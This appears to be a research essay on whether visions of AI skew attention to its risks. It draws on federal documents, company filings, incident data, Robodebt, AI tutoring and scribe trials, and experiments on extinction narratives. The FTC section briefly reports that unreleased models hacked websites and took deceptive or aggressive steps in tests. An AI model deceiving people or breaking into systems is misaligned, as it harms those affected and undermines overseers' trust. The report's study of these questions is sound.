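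Each sector's overall score is the square root of the average of its 24 squared divergences, so large divergences count for more. A sector with divergences of 0.9 and 0.1 on two risks scores 0.64, while one with 0.5 on both scores 0.5, although both average 0.5. Squaring also removes minus signs, so a sector that gets more attention than its rating suggests can score as badly as one that gets less.

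A second version of the score accounts for detail. It multiplies the share of documents by a depth factor and uses the square root of the result as coverage. The depth factor is 0.1 plus 0.9 times the fraction of those documents that describe measures in detail. In the hospital example, if 40% of the documents were detailed, the depth factor would be 0.46 and coverage would be √(0.20 × 0.46), or about 0.30. The divergence would fall from 0.55 to 0.45. If none were detailed, it would rise to 0.61.

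### Public offices, banks and hospitals

On the first score, finance and insurance had the largest divergence of any sector. The experts rated it extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks, including fraud, yet only 20% of the documents on fraud mention the sector, a divergence of 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. (An appendix to the paper swaps the definitions of fraud and cyberattacks, so the 20% may belong to cyberattacks.) With detail included, finance and health care had the two largest scores.

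Of the 684 documents, 392 mention public administration, more than any other sector except national security, and 269 of those describe measures in detail. This fits poorly with the simple claim that visions of AI-enabled institutions hide those institutions' risks. Governments have promised to transform their own offices, so if the claim were right, we would expect few rules about them. The experts, meanwhile, rated public administration as less vulnerable than other sectors to most risks.

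The most likely reason is that a government can give orders to its own agencies more easily than to banks. The figure may also be inflated, since a bill that requires an agency to report on AI could count as covering public administration even if it doesn't address how the agency uses AI. Still, the figures show that federal officials did not ignore AI in government.

Banks and hospitals can have rules even where the counts are low, because AGORA generally leaves out laws that apply to AI without being about it. A bank that refuses loans because of race breaks the law whether a clerk or a program made the decision. The provision that determines which clinical software the FDA regulates dates from 2016, so it is outside the period studied. Hung and colleagues concede that existing law may deal with some of the apparent gaps, though they doubt it deals with problems such as decisions that nobody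 can explain.

Counting mentions overstates how thoroughly the documents cover education. A third mention it, more than mention health care, but fewer than a quarter of that third discuss it in detail.

The count also gives every document the same weight. A bill that mentions AI in connection with research fellowships on river forecasting counts as much as a major executive order, and proposals count as much as enacted laws. The count is therefore better evidence of what officials wrote about than of what they required.

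The expert ratings are a questionable baseline too. The experts belong to the field being studied, so if visions have shaped what people in the field worry about, those visions may also have shaped the ratings. Expert opinion may still be the best available standard for harms that have not happened yet.

### Do incidents explain the pattern?

A simpler explanation for uneven attention is that people write about what has already gone wrong. *RiskNet* (2026), a collection of AI incidents in the news, uses the same 24 risks, so its most frequent categories can be compared with those in the federal documents. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) records which risks the world's 100 largest listed companies publicly acknowledge, so company statements can be added to the comparison.

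| Risk | Share of news incidents | Federal documents that mention it | Large companies that acknowledge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of capability or robustness | 20% | 38% | 18% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 18% | 16% | 35% |
| Fraud and manipulation | 12% | 23% | 29% |
| False information | 11% | 13% | 16% |
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 9% | 49% | 15% |
| Loss of privacy | 6% | 27% | 26% |

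The columns measure different things, so only their rankings can be usefully compared. Unreliable systems rank high in both the incidents and the federal documents, but otherwise the two rankings match poorly. Nearly half of the documents mention security weaknesses and more than a quarter mention privacy, although these account for few of the incidents. Swapping the figures for fraud and cyberattacks, in case their definitions were mixed up, would make little difference. The companies' ranking is somewhat closer to that of the incidents.

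Companies acknowledge discrimination more often than any other risk, though only 41% do so. Firms can be sued for it, which fits the explanation that law directs attention. Saeri and colleagues found no correlation between how severe experts thought a risk was and how many companies acknowledged it. Of the 13 companies that develop general-purpose AI, 11 acknowledged discrimination and only two acknowledged that AI might act against human goals. OpenAI and Anthropic are not in the sample because they were not listed companies.

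The risks that developers and academics write about do not closely match the incidents either. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) examined nearly 460,000 model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models, and compared the risks in them with those in research and in the AI Incident Database. Developers wrote mainly about technical problems and researchers about broader effects on society. Both wrote little about fraud and manipulation, which are common in the incidents.

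Incident databases are a weak standard, however, because they depend heavily on the press. Incidents that journalists ignore may never be recorded, so comparing papers with incidents partly means comparing academics' attention with journalists'. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, add that a database cannot measure risk without data on how many people use a system and how often they report problems. Fifty reports about chatbots and five about hospital software could mean that chatbots are more dangerous, or only that more people use them and more reporters write about them.

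A better test follows the same organisations before and after something goes wrong. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched AI incidents to the risk sections of companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. These sections must cover any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important. Of the 9,001 incidents in three databases, the researchers could compare 1,901 with filings from both before and after the incident.

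In half of these cases, the company mentioned that type of risk in neither filing. In another 44%, it had already mentioned the risk. The company mentioned that type of risk for the first time after the incident in only 5% of cases, and only 1% of incidents led to a revision that referred to the particular incident, product or harm. If incidents drove attention, the last two figures should be much higher. The researchers looked only as far as the next filing, though, so they would have missed companies that took longer to respond.

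Companies started to mention many more types of risk after ChatGPT appeared. The share of incidents whose risk type was missing from the filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies added risks at about the same time rather than copying the first firm to mention them, so Allmendinger and colleagues suspect a common cause. ChatGPT changed the visions, the products and the number of users at once, and their data cannot separate the effects of these changes.

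The filings cover two thirds of incidents in which a system failed or was attacked, but only 2% of those involving disinformation, damage to the news media or concentrated power. This is roughly what a rule written for investors should produce, since harm to the public rarely costs the company anything. The same effect appears within a single type of risk. Tesla warns investors about overreliance on its driver-assistance systems, while Alphabet, Meta and Snap mostly don't mention the equivalent risk from their chatbots.

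### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The strongest case for the incident explanation comes from the FTC. In December 2025 it set aside an order against an AI company, citing the Trump administration's action plan. On 14 October 2026, under the same president and the same chair, Andrew Ferguson, the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas.

Each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing, according to Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. Unreleased models had hacked websites or taken deceptive or aggressive steps in tests. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, had reported two weeks earlier that the inquiry came amid scrutiny of incidents that had not been public before. The week before the subpoenas, a White House task force that Ferguson co-chairs announced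 that AI companies must report incidents immediately.

The administration had not withdrawn its vision of rapid adoption, so that vision cannot explain why the FTC became stricter. The incidents probably explain it, but the link is uncertain because the FTC began the inquiry in the summer and, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, declined to comment further. Existing law probably helped set the inquiry's scope, since the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which would explain its interest in marketing.

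Visions may also have influenced which incidents came to light. AI companies test whether their models will deceive people or break into computers partly because others had warned for years that they might. They have less reason to test whether a benefits office stops checking a model's decisions. Deception or hacking can therefore show up in a laboratory before it harms any customer, while a failure to check decisions has to happen in a real office and be noticed by someone there.

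The FTC's earlier inquiry shows that harm from relying on a working product can get attention too. In September 2025, two months after the action plan appeared, the agency questioned companies including OpenAI, Meta, Google and xAI about children's safety with chatbots. Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025) called this a rare rebuke from the administration and linked it to reports of teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. Those deaths were shocking and the victims were named, whereas a clerk who gradually stops checking refusals gives reporters no single event to write about.

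## Field studies: AI in hospitals, schools and welfare offices

Company filings and news reports seldom record a failure that builds up slowly inside an office. To find one, researchers have to question the people who work there, or compare places that use an AI system with similar places that do not.

### Scientists who need the hype and staff who keep the faith

De Togni, Erikainen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the hype*, interviewed 30 people who developed or used AI and robots for health care: 18 scientists, 4 clinicians and 8 people who worked in industry or non-profit care. They were based in Britain, elsewhere in Europe, the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Most warned against exaggerated expectations, but several had gained from them. A scientist who studied social robots, which keep people company or remind them to take medicine, called the hype a "marketing gimmick"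 and admitted that it had brought in substantial funding.

Researchers still applying for their first major grants felt they had to show how promising their field was, while senior scientists with secure funding were more openly sceptical. The promise-requirement cycle would produce this pattern, because people who need the next grant have the most to lose by voicing doubts. Most interviewees saw more potential in applications such as diagnostic software than in social robots, but thought businesses and governments found robots more appealing because they seemed "cooler". If they were right, the hype was affecting which technologies got money as well as which risks got attention.

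Some of the interviewees' worries would remain however well the machines worked. One scientist, who had spent a career on care robots, wanted governments to pay human carers more. Many interviewees thought that promoters offered robots as a way to relieve exhausted, badly paid carers without hiring more of them. Other doubts are now out of date. A surgeon expected diagnostic chatbots to mistake a sore head for arthritis in the knee, which is no longer a typical error.

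De Togni and colleagues recruited interviewees through personal contacts and did not speak to carers or patients. Interviews from 2019 produced similar findings, though. For *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI*, Samuel, Diedericks and Derrick (2020) planned to ask 18 British and Canadian researchers about ethics, but the researchers kept bringing up exaggeration about AI instead. Nine of the ten in Britain did so. One suspected that people called their work "AI" because the label attracted money.

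A project can also leave out awkward questions by how it chooses its members. Samuel and Sims (2021), in *The UK COVID-19 contact tracing app as both an emerging technology*, interviewed eight people who had helped to develop or oversee a contact-tracing phone app that did not use AI. The experts steering the work had to broadly support building the app. One explained that members needed to be critical "without derailing it". Most of the eight had modest expectations in private, while ministers promised that the app would save lives. The government halted the trial of the first version in June 2020, reportedly over technical problems.

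When asked, patients and doctors can name risks that visions of AI omit. Winter and Carusi (2022), in *Professional expectations and patient expectations concerning the development of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, held a workshop for professionals and a focus group for patients and carers about software to detect pulmonary hypertension, a serious lung and heart condition that doctors often take two years to diagnose. Both groups welcomed earlier diagnosis but worried that doctors would lose skills by relying on the software. They also discussed who would be responsible for its conclusions. The researchers prompted part of this discussion by asking the professionals to imagine a future in which fewer doctors had the relevant experience. The study therefore shows that people recognise the risk, but not that they were already thinking about it.

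Eldercare staff in Sweden had much more experience of digital tools. In 2017, the government announced that Sweden would be the best in the world at using digital health technology by 2025. Morris, Thelandersson and Sandberg (2026), in *Digital Futures in an Ageing Society*, draw on 2024 interviews with 20 nurses, therapists and care managers. One auxiliary nurse described how a GPS alarm for people who might wander off sent her and a colleague to search a forest. They feared a man had gone into a lake, but he was at home watching television. Others described unconnected record systems and too many apps.

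Almost none of the Swedish staff blamed the technology. The nurse with the GPS alarm thought the municipality had bought the wrong one. Others blamed clients' failing eyesight, their dementia or their fear of new things. Morris and colleagues call this habit "tech love goggles". They use "the magic leap" for a related belief that problems nobody can solve today will disappear with time, often because the next generation of old people will be better with computers. The RAND researchers similarly blamed poor results on bad implementation, but unlike the Swedish staff, they had a forecast to defend.

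The Swedish case complicates the idea that distance from the work produces confidence. The staff saw failures every week and could describe them in detail, but remained hopeful about technology in general. Their hope may have come from desperation, since they expected far too few workers to care for an ageing population. A manager who surveyed their opinions of digitalisation, rather than asking about a recent day at work, would have found enthusiasm and missed the failures.

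Official visions seldom mention the work a false alarm creates, the time staff spend helping clients with their devices, or the pay of the carers whom the devices are supposed to relieve. Morris and colleagues add that people in their nineties may not live to see a working system, so they lose out when time and money are spent waiting for one. Sweden's vision did promise more efficient organisations, however, so staff who complained about incompatible records were complaining that this promise remained unmet.

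### Robodebt

The best-documented failure in a welfare office involved software far simpler than modern AI. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* pointed out that it "was not technically an AI system", and nothing in it learned from data. But it shared a promise common in visions of AI-enabled offices, that software can do officials' work at a fraction of the cost. Ministers expected the package of measures that contained it to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

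Australian benefits depend on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures often covered a whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the scheme's software divided a person's annual pay by 26 and compared the result with the income the person had declared for each fortnight on benefit. Where the average was higher, the department asked the person to prove that they had not under-reported their pay, and demanded repayment from anyone who failed to do so.

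Take someone who earned A$26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of the year, then lost the job and lived on benefits for the other 13:

- Real income: A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights, then nothing
- Averaged income: 26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights

This person truthfully declared no income while on benefit, but the software inferred A$1,000 of hidden pay every fortnight. To see the size of the false debt, suppose that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. (The real rules were more complicated.) The debt is then:

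13 × 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$5,850

The department could also add a penalty of 10%, which would bring the demand to A$6,435.

The mistake was to treat the tax office's yearly total, which was correct and correctly divided, as evidence of when the person earned the money. Steady pay for a year and higher pay for half of it can add up to the same total, so no calculation from that total alone can distinguish them. Many people had uneven incomes like this. According to The Conversation's *Why Robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, about 500,000 people started receiving Newstart, then the main unemployment benefit, during 2015–16, and 325,000 stopped.

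A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". According to its overview, quoted in the legal blog barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), officials used to review about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacting the person and, if necessary, the employer. By late 2016 the department was sending 20,000 notices a week. It left the compliance team's telephone number off them so that people would have to respond online. People needed payslips from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months.

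In pilots, only about 40% of people had made contact, so officials could have expected that many would never see or understand the notice. By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those the online system had processed.

Lawyers, journalists, charities and tribunal members all warned the government, and the royal commission traced what happened to each warning.

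| When | Warning | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | In-house lawyers doubted that averaging was consistent with the law | Left averaging out of the proposal to Cabinet and wrote that no new law was needed |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | The press reported false debts, and the main welfare charities' council wrote to the minister | Defended the scheme and attacked its critics |
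| Early 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked whether averaging was legal | Supplied a new in-house opinion in favour and a false explanation of why the old one no longer applied |
| Several years | Tribunal members cancelled debts because averaging could not prove them | Corrected those cases and went on averaging |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice rejected averaging | Never had the advice put into final form |
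| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, rejected averaging | Stopped raising debts on averages alone in November |

Some of the checks on the scheme ended up protecting it. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that its debts were accurate on the available information, and ministers quoted the report to critics for years. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so people could not use earlier wins in their own appeals. When a woman took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging.

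Responsibility was also divided between the department that ran the scheme and the one in charge of social security policy. The first was supposed to refer important tribunal rulings to the second but mostly did not, and the second took little interest until 2018. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet submission and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four people the inquiry had referred to it.

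The government eventually repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.75 billion in debts. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the inquiry heard from the mothers of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

Robodebt doesn't fit easily with the theory that visions keep people from looking for failures, because lawyers identified the central fault before Cabinet approved the scheme. The promised savings seem to have discouraged officials from admitting the fault, since asking employers for the missing payslips would have required the staff whom the scheme was meant to do without. But ministers who wanted to cut spending and look tough on welfare could have suppressed the same warnings about a scheme run on paper. Automation's clearest contribution was scale,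 since officials working by phone could never have pursued so many people.

The royal commission recommended giving anyone affected by an automated decision a clear route to review, publishing the rules and algorithms, and genuinely consulting front-line staff. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish its important first-level social security rulings. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported that the government accepted every recommendation at least in principle and would consider a law on automated decisions and a body to audit them.

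### A tutor for every child

Promoters of AI in education often describe a patient personal tutor for every pupil. Three randomised trials tested versions of this idea. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial in Sierra Leone. Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* (2026) covers a trial in Tennessee of Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the learning site Khan Academy, and Liu and colleagues' *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...* (2026) covers one at an American university.

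The results are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely students' scores are spread. A gain of 0.26 would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

| Trial | Who took part | How they used the tutor | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Fab AI | 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes | Teacher-led lessons, 12 hours requested over eight weeks | +0.26 in test scores |
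| Oreopoulos and Low | Low-performing students in 18 middle schools | Optional help during daily remedial mathematics, over two years | +0.06 to +0.08 in achievement per school year |
| Liu and colleagues | Students of 30 university instructors | Tutor built into the course | −0.37 in final grades, between sections of the same course |

In Sierra Leone, the researchers randomly chose half of the classes in each school and grade to use the tutor. Teachers in both groups had the same day of training. Teachers in the tutor group then introduced each topic, put students in pairs to share a device, led a discussion and summed up. An outside organisation wrote and ran the tests. Google's public summary, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, described the gain as 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical learning.

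That is a lot to gain in eight weeks, but the conversion is easy to misread. It implies that students in poorer countries typically progress by only about 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations a year. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, or roughly two months to three years on the same conversion. There is reasonably good evidence that the lessons helped, but only weak evidence of how much. Some students also dropped out of the data. The AEA RCT Registry lists 1,637 students at the end and 1,423 in the balanced panel, presumably those with results from both tests.

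*One Click Away* reports that students in Tennessee, who had the same kind of software, seldom used the tutor and rarely discussed mathematics with it in any depth. Their gains resembled those from Khan Academy without AI. A separate Stanford study, described by the LA School Report, found that students averaged about two minutes a week with an AI tutor in one district and about five in another. They were supposed to complete two half-hour sessions.

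Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, read the Tennessee result more hopefully in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, emphasising a gain of 0.14 standard deviations, the estimated effect of a full year of active participation. Both this and the trial's smaller figure are legitimate. The larger one estimates what a student gains by taking part, and the smaller one what a district gains by offering the program to students who may ignore it. The Sierra Leone researchers made a similar adjustment. Dividing their average effect by the 69% of students who reached 12 hours gives about 0.37, close to the 0.38 they reported for a student who completed the full course. A head teacher deciding how to spend a budget should look at the effect of offering a program, which is the smaller figure.

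The vision of AI tutoring leaves out what gets children to use a tutor. In Sierra Leone, teachers planned the lessons and put the tutor in front of every pair of students, and the researchers wrote that the intervention was "not a technological fix". They noted that voluntary take-up of new tools is usually around 5%. Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, who studied 83 Indian schools in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, likewise blamed the disappointing record of learning software on schools' difficulty in reorganising their routines around it. Sierra Leone's shortage of qualified teachers makes an AI tutor attractive there, but the trial's success depended on teachers.

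The vision also includes little about which children benefit. In Sierra Leone, a student who started one standard deviation ahead of another gained 0.195 more from the lessons. If the average effect applied to an average student, one who started one standard deviation above the mean would have gained about 0.45, and one who started one standard deviation below it about 0.06. A ministry that bought the tutor to help weaker students catch up could therefore widen the gap between stronger and weaker students even as it raised the average.

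The university result is the most worrying. A drop of 0.37 standard deviations would take a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Students may have let the tutor do the thinking, as many teachers fear, or they may have used it in place of better help. But Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, found that a tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations in an experiment with 334 university students preparing for an exam. Students with unlimited access did better than those who had to read on their own first, the opposite of what teachers worried about shortcuts would expect. However, the experiment covered only one period of study, and relying on the tutor could take a whole course to do harm.

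Promoters reported some of these problems themselves. Google's researchers found that stronger students gained more, and Khan told Chalkbeat that the tutor had been a "non-event" for most students. That counts against the prediction that promoters will be the last to report failures. But low use prevents the promised benefit, so a company has good reason to mention it and fix it. A better test of a company's candour would be whether it reported that students used its tutor eagerly but learned less.

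### Time for patients

Hospitals have adopted AI note-taking faster than most other AI tools. The software drafts the record from the audio of a consultation, and the doctor corrects it. Its promoters promise that doctors will spend less time at the keyboard and more time with patients.

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI scribes save doctors time on notes. They randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties at the University of California, Los Angeles, to one of two products or to neither for two months. Doctors with one product spent 9.5% less time on their notes than the comparison group, while the other product made no clear difference. Doctors used the tools in only about three visits in ten. They occasionally found significant errors in the draft notes, such as omissions.

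For a doctor who sees 20 patients a day and spends five minutes on each note, a saving of 9.5% is nine and a half minutes a day, or less than half a minute per patient. Products have improved since, and doctors who used them at every visit would probably save more. But a hospital could use the saved minutes to book another appointment instead of letting doctors spend longer with each patient. RAND's forecast likewise depended on what hospitals did with nurses' spare hours.

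The benefit may instead be to clinicians' wellbeing. In a trial with 66 clinicians in Wisconsin, those who used such a tool reported less exhaustion (Afshar et al., 2025). That is worth having even if nobody's appointment gets longer, but it is different from the promise of longer appointments.

Other hospital studies have looked for harm to doctors' skills. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after. This apparent loss of skill followed the introduction of a tool that worked. However, the comparison was not randomised, and the patients or the workload may also have changed.

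### What better models would change

These cases share five failures that the visions mostly leave out:

- **Non-use.** Students ignored the tutor, and doctors left the note-taker off in most visits.
- **Unclear responsibility.** Two Australian departments each left the tribunal's rulings to the other, and Swedish staff blamed buyers and users for faults in devices.
- **Shifted workload.** Benefit claimants had to find old payslips, nurses searched a forest, and doctors had to correct drafts.
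- **Weak appeal routes.** People could not see how the department had calculated a debt, and tribunal victories stayed private.
- **Loss of skill.** Polish doctors appeared to find fewer growths without AI, and university students with a tutor earned lower grades.

Non-use is the least neglected of the five, because policy documents often discuss slow adoption. The other four get much less attention.

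An obvious objection is that most of these cases involve weak technology. Expert systems were brittle, the GPS alarm was inaccurate, and Robodebt relied on simple arithmetic. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argued that regulators, companies and even critics tended to assume that AI systems worked, and then debated the ethics of products that often did not do what their makers claimed. They described impossible tasks, faulty design, breakdowns after release and exaggerated claims. This was true of much of the market in 2022. Current systems do many things that sceptics then doubted, so the assumption that a system works is now often correct.

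Better models remove some of these failures. A good tracker would have found the man in his armchair, and a more accurate note-taker leaves the doctor fewer mistakes to correct. A modern AI system could read payslips, write to employers and explain a debt plainly in the claimant's own language. It could also point out that averaging conflicts with the law, but that would have added little in Australia, where the government's own lawyers had already made that point in 2014 and officials had left it out of the proposal.

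People will probably use these tools more as the products improve, but quality was not the main obstacle in Tennessee. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor was "ready to go" for a keen student, but that most students did not use it that way. The tutor might do better if it started the conversation or if teachers insisted that students use it. Neither change requires a more capable model.

How much work AI shifts onto people depends partly on its accuracy and partly on who decides how to use the savings. Better drafts will reduce a doctor's evening work, but a manager can still fill the time saved with more patients. Claimants had to find payslips because the department chose to put the burden of proof on them. With a better model, the department could take back that burden or send more demands.

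Appeals could improve a lot, because claimants can now use AI to understand a decision and draft a challenge. But faster reviews can also lead to more wrong decisions. An office that goes from 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 a week makes 52 times as many decisions, so even if the software's error rate is a tenth of the officials', about five times as many people will get a wrong decision. When they appeal, they may also face a reviewer who knows that the system is nearly always right, or who consults the same model.

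Responsibility becomes harder to assign for a similar reason. An official can easily justify overruling a system that often makes mistakes. Once the system is right 99 times in 100, overruling it is a personal risk, while agreeing with it is safe even when it is wrong. A department can avoid this by naming someone who must answer for wrong decisions, whether a person or a system made them. Australia's inquiry had trouble finding such a person, even though the software was simple enough to explain in a paragraph.

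Loss of skill is the failure that better models are most likely to worsen, because people practise less when they can rely on a tool. Sometimes the loss is acceptable. Few people regret being unable to extract square roots by hand, and if software finds more growths than any doctor, patients may be better off even as doctors get worse at finding them. The loss is harmful where the institution still relies on people to catch the software's mistakes, or where its purpose is to teach the skill, as in a school. Short trials can easily miss the loss. The Sierra Leone trial lasted eight weeks and the Los Angeles trial two months. The Tennessee trial ran for two years, but its students hardly used the tutor.

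## Experiments: whether stories about AI change which risks people notice

Several research teams have tested whether reading about AI changes what people worry about. Most used frightening accounts because they wanted to settle an argument about human extinction.

### The distraction argument

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed the warning about extinction that Ursula von der Leyen later repeated. Critics replied that such talk draws attention away from harm AI already does. *Nature* wrote in an editorial that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes in its reply. Timnit Gebru, who founded DAIR, saw the warnings as a diversion by people who were also investing heavily in AI companies. In *Scientific American*, Hanna and Bender complained that too much published work on AI comes from company labs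 or academics with industry money.

The argument also appealed to people inside the industry. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, said that current problems deserved full attention. Some academics made a milder version of the argument. One interviewee in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* observed that vivid stories about superintelligence are easy to talk about, but that this does not make superintelligence the greatest risk.

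Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the reasoning. On their account, critics believe that talk of extinction has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It helps technology executives dominate policy discussions, in which they argue for regulating themselves.
- It lets AI companies direct public debate towards future risks.
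- It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

If it has these effects, the critics conclude, it distracts people from the harm AI does today.

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Executives have long dominated policy discussions in other industries, and tobacco and energy firms usually played risks down. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues also denied that attention to one risk must reduce attention to another, though they acknowledged some trade-offs. For example, money spent removing bias from training data may do little to stop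 a model from pursuing its own goals.

Their doubts about causation are well founded. Their evidence that no distraction occurred is weaker because it consists mostly of examples. They point out that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while fear of extinction spread, but it might have grown faster without the competition. The governor's veto shows the governor's position, but legislators had still spent time on the bill. Uuk also has a stake in the dispute because he works for the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development.

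### Headlines about catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The experiments ran in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a catastrophe. Another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to sound like *The New York Times* so that the style was uniform.

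Participants then rated catastrophic risks, present harms and benefits on how capable AI was of causing each one, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened. The table compares people who read the catastrophe headlines with people who read nothing.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
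| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
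| Likelihood of present harms | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all of them were false, about three or four would pass the usual 5% test by chance (69 × 0.05 = 3.45), so the adjustment sets a stricter standard for each result.

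The headlines raised people's worry about catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Worry about present harms did not fall overall. Six of the seven estimates are above zero, although only one is statistically clear. The seventh is a drop of 0.42 in May, which would have supported the distraction argument if it had been replicated. In June, the researchers asked more people the same question and found a small rise. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as May's.

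Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, even though a catastrophe for humanity would be far worse than a biased decision. Some may not have taken the question literally and instead rated how much an issue mattered to them.

A more important limit is that participants rated each risk separately, so they could raise one score without lowering another. When attention is measured as a share, a larger share for one risk leaves less for the rest. Participants in the first two experiments also ranked outcomes, which forces a choice, but Hoes and Gilardi based their conclusion on the ratings. They also measured opinions right after people had read a few headlines, whereas critics of extinction talk worry about years of coverage.

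Hoes concluded in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and says the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments do not support so broad a statement, because they did not examine laws, budgets or research agendas.

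### Which warnings move people

Longer texts also change some opinions about AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, questioned 97 Americans before and after they read excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks. Afterwards, these readers took a worse view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence that testing could make it safe. The Bayes factor, which measures how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another, was about 147,000 in favour of a change for AI's effect on society and 37 for safety testing.

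The same readers hardly changed their minds about how much users and developers are to blame for AI's harms, or about whether AI will replace human workers. These results fit those of Hoes and Gilardi, since a frightening text again changed some opinions without reducing concern about jobs. However, this part of the study had no comparison group, and the questions about safety testing differed before and after the reading, which may explain part of the change in those answers. In a test with another 718 people, it made little difference whether the text described AI in human terms, as something that thinks and decides.

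Live events may have larger effects on the people who attend them. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% before a Harvard talk to 70% afterwards. People who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. However, the audience was hardly typical of the public, since its median estimate was already so high before the talk.

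Changing people's opinions is easier than getting them to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while extinction came last in every demographic group. They also found that few people searched online for "AI regulation" until late August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. The researchers work for campaigning organisations that want the public to demand rules on AI, including rules against catastrophe, so the poor result for extinction was unwelcome to them.

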